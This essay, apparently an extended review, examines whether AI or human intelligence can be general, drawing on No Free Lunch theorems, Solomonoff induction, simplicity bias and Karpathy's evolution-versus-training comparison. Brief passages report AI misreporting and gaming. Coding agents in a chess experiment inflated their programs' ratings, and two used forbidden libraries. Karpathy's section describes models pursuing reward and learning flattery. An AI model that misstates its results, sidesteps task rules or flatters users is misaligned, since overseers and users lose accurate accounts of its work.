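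One could object that this confuses how well people do a task with how many tasks they can do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition that separates the two. *Capability* is how difficult a task an agent can manage, on average, and *generality* concerns how the tasks it can solve are distributed. A fully general agent covers all tasks up to the same level of difficulty. On this definition, an agent that can do only easy tasks could be fully general if it can do all of them, so losing to a computer wouldn't by itself count against Carlsen's generality.

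But the definition measures difficulty by the resources a task needs, which supports LeCun's view. If a cheap chip can play superb chess, then chess is an easy task. Walking across a cluttered room is hard, since robots still struggle with things any cat can do. (Roboticists call this reversal Moravec's paradox.) People can cross the room but fail at superb chess and at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads. An agent with such an uneven profile isn't general in this sense. This conclusion depends on measuring resources on a computer, though. For a brain, which works slowly but does a great deal at once, chess might take many resources and walking few.

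### The argument from finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that general systems will lose to specialised ones. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Every learner has a limited supply of energy, memory, time and data.
2. The more of this supply a learner spends on a task, the better it does at that task.
3. What it spends on one task does nothing for the others.
4. So if two learners have equal supplies, the one that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them than the one that spreads its supply over many.
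5. If the number of tasks is infinite, the share left for each falls to zero, and no learner can be good at them all.

This argument is separate from the No Free Lunch theorem, although they present it as a restatement. The theorem would apply even to a learner with unlimited energy and memory, while the argument from finite resources would still apply if every task had a simple pattern, as long as learning each pattern used up some of the learner's resources.

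It also needs premise 3, which Goldfeder and colleagues don't state and which is false for many pairs of tasks. For example, learning to read helps with both law and medicine. Suppose that learning any one of ten tasks from scratch takes 100 units of computing. If the tasks share nothing, learning all ten takes 1,000 units. If 90 of the 100 units are used to learn things that all ten tasks need, the total is 90 + 10 × 10 = 190 units. A specialist with 190 units could still use them all on one task, and by premise 2 it would do better at that task, though perhaps not by much if it was already good after the first 100.

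A learner that faces infinitely many tasks needs unlimited resources, even if the tasks share them, as long as each new task requires something extra. But nobody needs an AI that can do infinitely many tasks. For a long, finite list of useful tasks, the resources needed for generality depend on how much the tasks have in common, which only experiments can establish.

Goldfeder and colleagues offer some evidence for premise 3. Ecologists have found that adapting to one way of life often makes an organism worse suited to others. A species that lives in many environments tends to have some useful traits for each, but not the ideal combination for any of them. Similarly, training a neural network on several tasks at once can make it worse at one of them if the tasks compete for the network's capacity or push its weights in opposite directions. Researchers call this negative transfer. Yet the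 same kind of training improves performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence therefore shows that premise 3 holds for some combinations of tasks.

Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind designed and trained it for that one problem, and it became far more accurate than earlier methods. They conclude that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would probably not match a specialist at either. This follows only if the generalist has no more resources than the specialist. With twice the resources, it could in principle devote as much to each task as that task's specialist does. Developers can also afford to spend more on a system that will do many jobs.

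Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that the protein-and-laundry AI might match the specialists if it specialised internally, for example by sending each problem to a different part of its network. They treat the large models that already work this way as a concession to specialisation. But such a model is still one system that does many things, and a brain with a visual cortex and a motor cortex has a similar arrangement. With this exception, the argument is about how a general system would have to work inside, and it no longer gives much reason to think that there can't be one.

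The plans these researchers favour also rely on tasks having a lot in common, so that what a system learns for one helps with the next. LeCun says today's protein models are specialised, but he hopes scientists will be able to train one generic model on data from many sources and then adjust it with a small amount of data from a particular experiment. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, as a way to acquire "generic knowledge".

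Search poses a different difficulty. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, based on the idea that one can solve any problem by searching for a solution, given a way to check whether a proposed solution is good. LeCun says they hadn't realised how quickly such searches become hopeless. There are 181,440 possible round trips through 10 cities and about 61 quadrillion through 20. Goldfeder and colleagues add that planning in an arbitrary environment is intractable in the worst case, so an agent has to restrict the environments it handles and exploit their regularities. That is a good argument against an agent that can handle every computable environment, but it matters less for the planning people need done, since a delivery company can usually make do with a good route rather than the best one.

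### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis replied on X within days that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But a Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and Hassabis described brains and AI foundation models (large models, such as language models, that developers adapt to many uses) as approximate Turing machines. In theory, he said, the architecture of such a system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

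Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they haven't confused anything, because they deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, finite memory, time and attention confine us to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

They are right on this point, and chess shows why. Someone with a pencil, enough paper and a printout of a chess program could follow the program by hand and play exactly as well as the computer. But Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, timed one fairly modest chess program at about 4.2 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need seven weeks without sleep to do one second of the program's work. The chip in LeCun's $30 gadget could run any program if it had unlimited memory, so that ability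 can't be what makes a brain more general than the gadget. Running a program is also different from learning it, because the person with the printout didn't have to discover how to play chess well.

Hassabis had a better argument. He thought it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering". Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Hunter-gatherers did not have to design airliners, though one can reply that they did have to plan, make tools and reason about causes, as engineers do. However, if that puts aircraft design within the range, the range will also include most of what people mean when they call human intelligence general.

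### Building the tool instead of doing the task

Byrnes thinks Richards was picturing the wrong kind of AI. Richards imagined a trained model that would have to contain the skills of both folding proteins and managing traffic, whereas Byrnes imagines an agent that can go and get a skill it lacks. If asked to fold a protein when it doesn't know how, the agent downloads AlphaFold. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, it starts reading papers and textbooks and tries to invent it.

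Byrnes makes the point by adding "building a system for" to the front of each item on Richards's list, which makes it much less obvious that one agent couldn't do them all. He asks whether the young John von Neumann, an exceptionally versatile mathematician, could build a state-of-the-art program for folding proteins if he had 30 years, a computing cluster and everything scientists have published on the subject. He then asks whether von Neumann could build a robot traffic guard if he had a robotics lab and money for technicians instead. His answer both times is "I dunno! But maybe!" Byrnes grants that folding proteins and directing traffic have no skills in common, but argues that designing and building a system for one has a lot in common with doing so for the other. He adds that even if von Neumann couldn't write good advertising copy, an AI like him could train another AI that could.

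This directly challenges premise 3. Building tools for two tasks may involve much of the same work, even if an agent doing the tasks itself would find nothing in common between them.

Acher and Jézéquel's experiment comes close to testing this with chess. Acher asked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for chess programs in 17 programming languages and supplied no chess knowledge. The agents produced 34 programs. The strongest, in Java, was rated about 2,096 on the Elo scale, the level of a good club player or a weak expert. A player with a 200-point lead on that scale wins about three points out of four. A typical program in a mainstream language took seven prompts and about $40 of computing.

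Language models had been much worse at choosing moves themselves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3, set to a low level of reasoning, had the highest rating, about 758. The coding agents ran on newer models, which also play better, so not all of the gap comes from building a program instead of playing. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro finished its games roughly level with the chess program Stockfish set to 2,200, although it picked each move from a list of candidates that Stockfish supplied.

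The experiment supports Byrnes, with some reservations. Programmers have published chess program designs for decades, and the agents used the standard ones, so they didn't have to invent anything comparable to AlphaFold. Most also overrated their programs by 200 points or more, and one claimed 2,481 for a program that Acher and Jézéquel measured at 1,403. An agent that builds tools for unfamiliar jobs has to know whether the tools work, but many of these agents tested their programs in too few games, played too fast.

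Two of the agents used existing chess libraries for the rules of the game when they were supposed to write everything themselves. Acher and Jézéquel treat this as cheating because they wanted to know what the agents could write in each language. If the agents had only needed to play chess well, using a library would have been sensible, and downloading Stockfish would have been better.

If tools count for machines, they have to count for people too, and that makes LeCun's examples look weaker. People built the $30 gadget, and Yampolskiy's list of things no human can do explicitly covers only humans without computers. A team of adults might even be able to repair the scrambled optic nerve, though the child's visual cortex might never learn to unscramble the signals itself. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so an engineer could record which fibres tend to be active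 together, work out which ones came from neighbouring points, and build a second device to put them back in order.

Byrnes's reply changes the question from what a mind can do to what it can learn or arrange to have done. In research and engineering, that is often the question people care about. It matters less for a surgeon whose patient starts bleeding, because the surgeon has no time to build anything. The reply also doesn't show that any intelligence is universal, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it does. By "general" he means "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather".

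### If people are specialised too

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for **superhuman adaptable intelligence** instead of artificial general intelligence. Such an intelligence could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

Although the proposal is to embrace specialisation, its definition covers everything people can do and more, as does Byrnes's tool-building agent, and most people would call a system that met it general. Speed is also an incomplete measure of adaptability. If one system learns to fold proteins in a day and to drive in a year, and another does the reverse, we can't tell from speed alone which is more adaptable. Someone has to decide how much each task matters, as Chollet does by choosing values for tasks and Legg and Hutter do by weighting environments.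 Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

Still, they are right that people are specialised. Evolution and experience shaped people on a limited range of problems, so a language model's limited training scope doesn't by itself show that it is less general than people. A critic has to name some tasks that people can do or learn and machines can't. The answer may also depend on which people are compared. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a sociological comparison, because people differ so much in education, culture and the tools they have.

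Even if no intelligence is fully general, some can still be more general than others. A cat and an engineer are both specialised, but the engineer can learn far more. LeCun himself thinks there is a large gap between people and current AI. He said in early 2026 that developers have to train a language model for every situation it may encounter, whereas people can plan for new situations because they use a mental model of the world to predict what their actions will do.

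## The view that one learner can be general enough for our world

In 2017, two years before he proposed his measure of intelligence, Chollet argued that there is "no such thing" as general intelligence. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* disputes the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people could design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. Chollet cited the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, a Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight limbs.

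Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Like Hassabis, he thinks a learner can be very general in our world, even though none can be general over every possible task.

### An ordered universe

Yudkowsky accepts the theorems but argues that they average over worlds where, unlike in ours, the past is no guide to the future. Even though natural selection never prepared anyone to work on the Moon, astronauts could do it because what people learn from experience on Earth still holds there. People would stop functioning if the next electron's charge had nothing to do with the last one's, so we aren't absolutely general. But the problem our brains solve is much broader than the one an octopus solves.

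He makes this precise with rules for predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the flips. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The table shows the total loss of these two rules, and of a rule that always gives heads a 50% chance, on four sequences of 1,000 flips, where a lower total is better. The loss on each flip is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the rule gave to the side that came up, so the loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50% and 2 bits if it was 25%.

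| Rule | 500 heads, no pattern | 730 heads, no pattern | 70 heads, no pattern | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 | 1,410 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,005 | 846 | 372 | 924 |

The 73% rule does best on the coin it suits and very badly on the others. Laplace's rule comes within 5 bits of it on that coin and also does well on a coin that strongly favours tails. When the sequence has 500 heads and no pattern, there is nothing to learn, and trying to learn adds only 5 bits to the total for Laplace's rule over 1,000 flips. A person would do far better on the last sequence because she would notice the repetition, which Laplace's rule cannot represent.

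Across all possible sequences of 1,000 flips, neither of the other rules does better on average than the one that stays at 50%. But Yudkowsky thinks some of these predictors are clearly more general than others, judged by the sequences our world tends to produce. He ranks people above Laplace's rule, and an ideal method called Solomonoff induction above people.

In his view, whether a human brain could control an octopus's body is an empirical question and not a very relevant one. The motor cortex might never manage it, but people at a console could probably learn to steer a robot octopus, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

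### What the reply refutes

Yudkowsky also argues, in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, that any limit these theorems place on machines must also apply to brains, since brains are physical systems too. Human intelligence works despite any such limit, so the theorems can't prevent a machine from working at least as well. He grants that some similar theorems do restrict us, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines.

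This refutes anyone who thinks that No Free Lunch stops machines from matching people, but not Chollet, who applied the theorem to people too and concluded that we are specialised. The better argument against him is that the universe is ordered. If the only problems we give up are patternless ones, we can be specialised in "being human" and still be extremely capable. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Byrnes treats the whole world's research and development as one AI that produces original papers every few minutes in every field, then imagines everyone in it thinking a thousand times faster. The theorem does not rule out such a system.

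Neither argument shows that training on data chosen by developers produces a learner as general as a person. The existence of brains proves only that some physical process can produce such a learner. We can also know that the world has order without knowing which inductive bias suits it, as the earlier results on uneven weightings of problems showed. Supporters of this view therefore need to say what kind of order the world has and how one learner could exploit it across many problems.

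### Replacing the uniform average

They usually answer that the world's data have short descriptions. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million ones has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program of a few words can print it. A record of a million coin tosses, with one bit per toss, almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, which is close to the maximum for its length, because the program has to contain the string.

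Nearly all strings are like the second one. There are fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of the $n$-bit strings can be shortened by $k$ bits or more. For $k = 20$, that is about one string in 500,000. The uniform average in the No Free Lunch theorems is therefore almost entirely over noise.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replaced the uniform average over functions used in no free lunch theorems with one that gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. They proved that, under this weighting, some algorithm has an expected error below ½ on yes-or-no labels if the number of inputs is large enough and all but a fixed number of them are in the training set.

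The algorithm in the proof is simple. If every training label is "yes", it answers "yes" for all other inputs. Otherwise it performs at least as well as chance. This works because the function that always gives "yes" keeps a fixed share of the total weight however many inputs there are, while the shares of functions that give "yes" on all the training inputs but deviate elsewhere shrink towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", since an error just below ½ is hardly better than guessing.

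Their second algorithm picks the simplest function that fits the training data, and it does well on structured problems if the training data are good. They illustrate this condition with the 16 four-bit strings, each correctly labeled by its first bit. Suppose the learner sees the labels of only the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111. These are all 0, so the simplest function that fits them is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If a coin toss had decided whether it saw each string, it would very likely have found the right rule. So even a learner with an ideal preference for simplicity can go wrong when its training scope is too narrow.

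### Are real data simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real datasets have short descriptions. They used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program needed to decompress it. After they randomly shuffled the data, it compressed to 836.7 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.69 after. If the review data had been random, the chance of compressing it that much would have been below 1 in $10^{1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$.

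Labels could also be compressed, using trained neural networks. In a harder test, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data about such things as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each entry in a row into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting pictures. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually related. The neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, yet the networks predicted the labels well. This suggests that a learner with the wrong bias for a problem can still have enough of a more generic bias to learn it. The result is compatible with LeCun's prediction that the child with the scrambled optic nerve would see less well than others.

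Goldblum and colleagues explain most of this success with a bound on error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error of the trained network $h$ on its $n$ training examples, $R(h)$ is its expected error on new ones, and $K(h)$ is the length in bits of a self-contained program for it. Take the spam filter with its 50,000 emails and let $\delta$ be 1%. If the filter compresses to 1,000 bits, its error on new mail is at most 8.4 percentage points above its error in training. If it compresses only to a million bits, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

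They also tested whether one learner could handle both small and large datasets, for which developers usually choose different networks. GoogLeNet, a small network, scored 93.8% on the small image collection CIFAR-10, where a large vision transformer scored 72.0%. On the much bigger ImageNet, the transformer scored 81.1% and GoogLeNet 69.8%. A combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on the larger one, scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. On a third collection, CIFAR-100, the combination scored 72.0%, a little below GoogLeNet's 75.2%. The team fitted the combination separately to each collection, so the results are evidence for one general method of learning, but they don't show that one trained system can do all the tasks.

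### Solomonoff induction

A learner doesn't have to choose a single rule before it sees the data. It can mix the predictions of many rules and shift its trust towards those that do well. Suppose the rules are $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$, with starting weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ that add up to at most 1. The mixture gives a sequence $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

Since every term in the sum is at least zero, $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_i\nu_i(x)$ for each rule. Taking logarithms gives

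$$L(\xi, x) - L(\nu_i, x) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

where $L$ is the total loss in bits. The left-hand side is the mixture's regret, meaning how much more it loses than rule $i$. The limit on it is the same for every sequence and doesn't grow as the sequence gets longer.

A mixture can combine the three rules in the table with a fourth, the pattern rule, which predicts that heads, tails, tails will repeat forever. The 50% rule gets a weight of ½, Laplace's rule ¼, and the other two ⅛ each. On the repeating sequence, the pattern rule loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 3 bits in 1,000 flips, compared with 924 for Laplace's rule. After six flips, the pattern rule has about 92% of the weight. On the other three sequences, the mixture loses at most 1,001, 845 and 374 bits, each within 3 bits of the best rule's loss.

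Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mixture of this kind that includes every possible program. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so the mixture's regret against it is at most about $\ell$ bits. If a 1,000-bit program could predict tomorrow's weather as well as anyone can, Solomonoff induction's total loss would exceed that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, however many days it forecast.

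This doesn't contradict the No Free Lunch theorems. Byrnes points out that Solomonoff induction does worse than chance forever on some strings of bits, such as the string defined by taking, at every step, the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. But no program can print that string, so the method fails only on sequences that no other program could predict perfectly either.

### What a better predictor must already contain

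A limit of 1,000 bits is generous to the rival if most of its code has nothing to do with the data. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper result, which also takes account of what the learner can look up:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p:x) + c$$

- $x$ is the data, as a string of bits.
- $q$ is everything the learner can consult, such as its stored files and a copy of the web. Ebtekar and colleagues call this its information vantage point.
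- $M^q$ is Solomonoff induction with access to $q$.
- $p$ is the code of a rival predictor, including any data inside it, and $\mu_p$ gives the rival's predictions.
- $MI^q(p:x)$ is the amount by which the loss of $M^q$ on $x$ would fall if it could also read $p$.
- $c$ is a constant that depends only on the computer used as a reference.

The proof uses the mixture bound. If Solomonoff induction were given $p$, its mixture would include a short program that runs the rival, so it would lose at most $c$ bits more than the rival. Without $p$, it loses $MI^q(p:x)$ bits more than it would with $p$, by definition. Adding the two amounts gives the theorem.

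So a rival can do substantially better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data that is missing from $q$. A program containing next year's football results would beat Solomonoff induction at predicting them, but only because it contains them. A neural network that starts from a billion random numbers has very long code, but those numbers contain no information about the data, so they give it no advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information. An engineer can give an AI all the information she has, but she cannot invent useful facts about data she hasn't seen.

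Evolution could give a newborn only a finite head start over Solomonoff induction at predicting anything. If we ignore the machinery a cell needs to read the human genome, then at 2 bits per letter the genome could provide a total lead of at most about 6 billion bits. Spread over the 15.1 trillion tokens on which the K2 Team first trained its model, that is 0.0004 bits per token. Real learners are much less efficient than Solomonoff induction, and for them the head start could matter a great deal.

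The guarantee also only compares Solomonoff induction with other methods. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can be sure that no realistic alternative will predict much better, but not that Solomonoff induction will predict accurately. In a world of coin tosses, for example, it predicts badly, and so does every other method.

### Simple in which language?

The weights in Solomonoff induction depend on the programming language, as do those in Legg and Hutter's measure. The rigged formula $f_2$ takes more symbols to write than $f_1(x) = x$, but someone could design a language in which $f_2$ is a single command and $f_1$ takes a whole page. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference among sequences counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They ask Goldblum and colleagues what their datasets are simple *relative to*. The past success of our usual languages doesn't answer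 this, because No Free Lunch also undermines appeals to past success.

The standard defence is that a program can begin with a translator from one language to another. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, changing the language changes the regret by at most about 1,000 bits. That hardly matters to a learner with a billion bits of data. But the three examples that $f_1$ and $f_2$ both fit contain about 13 bits of labels, and with those examples the choice of language decides which function the learner prefers.

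Ebtekar and colleagues therefore prefer predictors that are *accessible* to the learner, given what it already has. One could specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing out the whole play, compressing it, giving a command that downloads it, or giving its title to someone who knows it by heart. The shortest option depends on what one already has. Similarly, $f_1$ is more accessible than $f_2$, because anyone could write a program that settles on $f_1$ after one example, but nobody can single out $f_2$ before seeing all three. If a learner has access to a more suitable programming language, that language is part of $q$.

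This is a good reason not to worry about rigged languages that nobody uses. But it makes the guarantee depend on what the learner has access to, which for a language model includes its training data. Suppose the web pages in $q$ cover medicine but not plumbing. A rival that contains a plumber's manual may do better on plumbing, by up to the value of the information in the manual, until the learner has enough experience to catch up. Training scope therefore still matters to the ideal learner, because it can leave the learner at a limited disadvantage in each field the training data omits.

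### The price in computation

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Some programs never finish, and no general method can tell which ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why restricting the method to something computable doesn't rescue it, using an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam:

1. Take any predictor that a computer can run.
2. Ask it for the probability of the next bit being 0 or 1, and write down whichever bit it considers less likely. If it gives both 50%, write down either.
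3. Repeat this forever.

The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step. But the procedure that generates the sequence is a program, so another predictor could run it and predict the whole sequence correctly. Therefore, no computable predictor is close to the best computable one on every sequence. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the same limit applies to brains.

Sterkenburg thinks this undermines the whole claim to universality. A defender could assume that nature produces only computable sequences, but that is a substantive assumption and hard to evaluate. A defender could instead claim only that Solomonoff induction does about as well as any method we could use, but then it is odd to choose a method we can't use as our standard. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the proof and defend the idealisation as a description of what learners approach as they get more computing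 power.

It is unclear how closely a learner with limited computation can approach Solomonoff induction, which needs little data because it applies unlimited computation to what it has. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, even if each ran only briefly. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design used in most language models, but they leave aside the trade-off between computing time and data.

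The argument from finite resources applies again here because of that trade-off. With a limited computing budget, a specialist with the right shortcut built in can beat a general learner that has to search for it, even if the general learner could find it eventually. The theorem does not rule this out.

### General relative to what?

*The Relativity of AGI* defines a system's generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, within a stated budget of computing, memory, data, time and tools. A tiny change in the distribution can therefore decide whether a system counts as general. If the standard is success on 95% of tasks and a system barely meets it, the system will fail once 1% of the weight moves from tasks it can do to tasks it can't.

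Yudkowsky would accept that generality depends on the distribution, since he ranks his predictors only by the sequences our world tends to produce. A system well above the standard would stay above it after a small change in the distribution. When scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability can change the average by at most 0.01. A large change could put the system below the standard, and its developers may not know how far the tasks it will meet differ from those they tested.

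Theorem 3 of Ebtekar and colleagues, which bounds a rival's lead, seems to escape this relativity because it holds for every string of data and involves no distribution. It can do so because its guarantee is weaker, only that the learner will not fall far behind its rivals. It also doesn't account for limits on resources. To say how well a real system will do at the tasks people give it, we still have to specify the tasks and the resources.

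### Do neural networks share the preference for simplicity?

Trained language models favour simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which gives a sequence starting 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured each sequence's complexity by the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, roughly as in Solomonoff's weighting. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions.

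GPT-3 had been trained on a large amount of human text, so the preference might have come from that text. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 models generate 100,000 sequences of 100 bits before training and another 100,000 after. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
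| Random bits | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, middle | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

The untrained models differ from chance by far more than luck could explain, and Goldblum and colleagues conclude that language models prefer simplicity before they see any data. But the difference is only about 0.36, less than 1% of the drop after training. A gap of that size would appear if one sequence in 270 were a single bit repeated 100 times and the rest were random. On this measure, nearly all of the preference comes from training, though the measure is crude because it detects only repetition.

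Other evidence for a built-in bias toward simplicity comes from simpler networks. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes how Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave networks random weights and found that they tended to compute simple functions of zeros and ones. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that in wide networks, an unusually large share of possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore likely to find one of these settings. They caution that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program, and that the consequences for practical training are still unclear.

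Researchers have also trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the output of random programs. Transformers predicted it best, but did worse on sequences of lengths they hadn't trained on. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the random programs supplied the structure and the network learned it by ordinary optimisation. Ebtekar and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that no training data can determine what a network does with new inputs, so some of the success must come from the network's own bias. Both points seem right, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the success comes from the training data and how much from the network's bias.

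Even a strong preference for simplicity would not fully explain why networks generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems are about small *classes* of rules. Accounts of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual rule a network learns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this to good predictions. The error bound that Goldblum and colleagues use does not supply the connection, because it holds for any weighting of rules chosen in advance, including one that favours complicated rules. Simple rules do well only if the world is simple in the same sense. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) states this condition and adds that the same bias would probably do harm on more random data.

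Transformers also have trouble learning some simple rules. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of input, while a very short program can loop for as long as a problem requires. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure, and that they often learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation, but it can still only work with a finite length of text.

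## The view that natural selection makes broader minds than developers do

Even if one learner could handle nearly everything in our world, developers might never produce it, because their training may not favour breadth. Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models, and he expects animals to come out broader. His essay is only about a page long, but it contains an argument with four steps:

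1. Animals face many tasks at once, and rivals and predators that adapt to them make some of these tasks harder.
2. An animal that fails at any of these tasks may die, so selection removes minds with a serious weakness.
3. Text imitation, rewards for set tasks and the approval of users shape a language model, and a model can fail at a task without dying.
4. So animals are under more pressure to be general, and language models end up good at some things and oddly bad at others.

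### One fatal weakness

Two hypothetical animals each have to survive ten dangers before they can breed. The first has a 90% chance of surviving each danger. The second has a 99% chance of surviving each of nine dangers and a 10% chance of surviving the tenth. Their averages are 90% and 90.1%, so a developer who ranked them by average would slightly prefer the second. But an animal has to survive all ten, so the chances multiply. The first animal lives to breed 35% of the time and the second only 9%.

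Karpathy is therefore right that the risk of death can even out a set of abilities, but it evens out only those that an animal's way of life requires. A mole can survive without being able to fly. Zador says that animals solve the same few problems (feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating) repeatedly, with perhaps minor changes, and that they are under strong pressure to learn only what they need to survive. Spiders can hunt from birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. If one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth, and another has 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second, other things being equal.

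Learning is useful when the surroundings change within an animal's lifetime, because inborn routines can't adapt that quickly. This supports Karpathy's point about adversaries, since a rival that changes its tactics is one such change. But nearly every animal has rivals or predators, and only humans do calculus, so many tasks and clever enemies clearly aren't enough to produce a broad mind, though they may be necessary.

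### What a language model can get away with

Karpathy thinks rewarding a language model for solving set problems leads it to guess the task and pursue the reward. Companies also compare versions of a model on users and keep the ones that bring people back each day, which encourages flattery.

Most of the training signal is still prediction error, and prediction errors add up instead of multiplying. If a skill matters for one token in a million, and a model without it loses 10 extra bits each time, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per token. Training will do little to reduce a loss that small. Karpathy's example of a strange weakness is that models couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". This test is slightly unfair because models receive text as tokens, not letters, and the next model may well pass it, but a learning signal that adds up errors still allows rare failures.

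The pressure on language models may still be broad. Human text touches on most things people do, and Karpathy describes a model as able to imitate any part of its training data. Companies also have less room to fail than his argument requires, because customers can switch to a competitor if a model fails at something they want. This gives developers a reason to train on that failure. If they wanted a more even set of abilities, they could also score models by their worst result or by the product of their scores. Karpathy describes how companies train models now, but they could train them differently.

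### The genomic bottleneck

The genome's small capacity may be a better reason to expect natural selection to produce broad minds. The human genome's 3 billion letters hold about 6 billion bits, which *Lost in translation* compares to the contents of an old compact disc. Even if each of the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses (the connections between its neurons) took only one bit to describe, a full description would be about 17,000 times too big for the genome. At Zador's figure of 37 bits per synapse, it would be over 600,000 times too big.

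The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which needs about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold about 200 million bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), so selection could in principle have specified the worm's wiring connection by connection. The human genome is too small to do this for our brains, so selection had to find rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which takes a few words and can wire a grid of any size.

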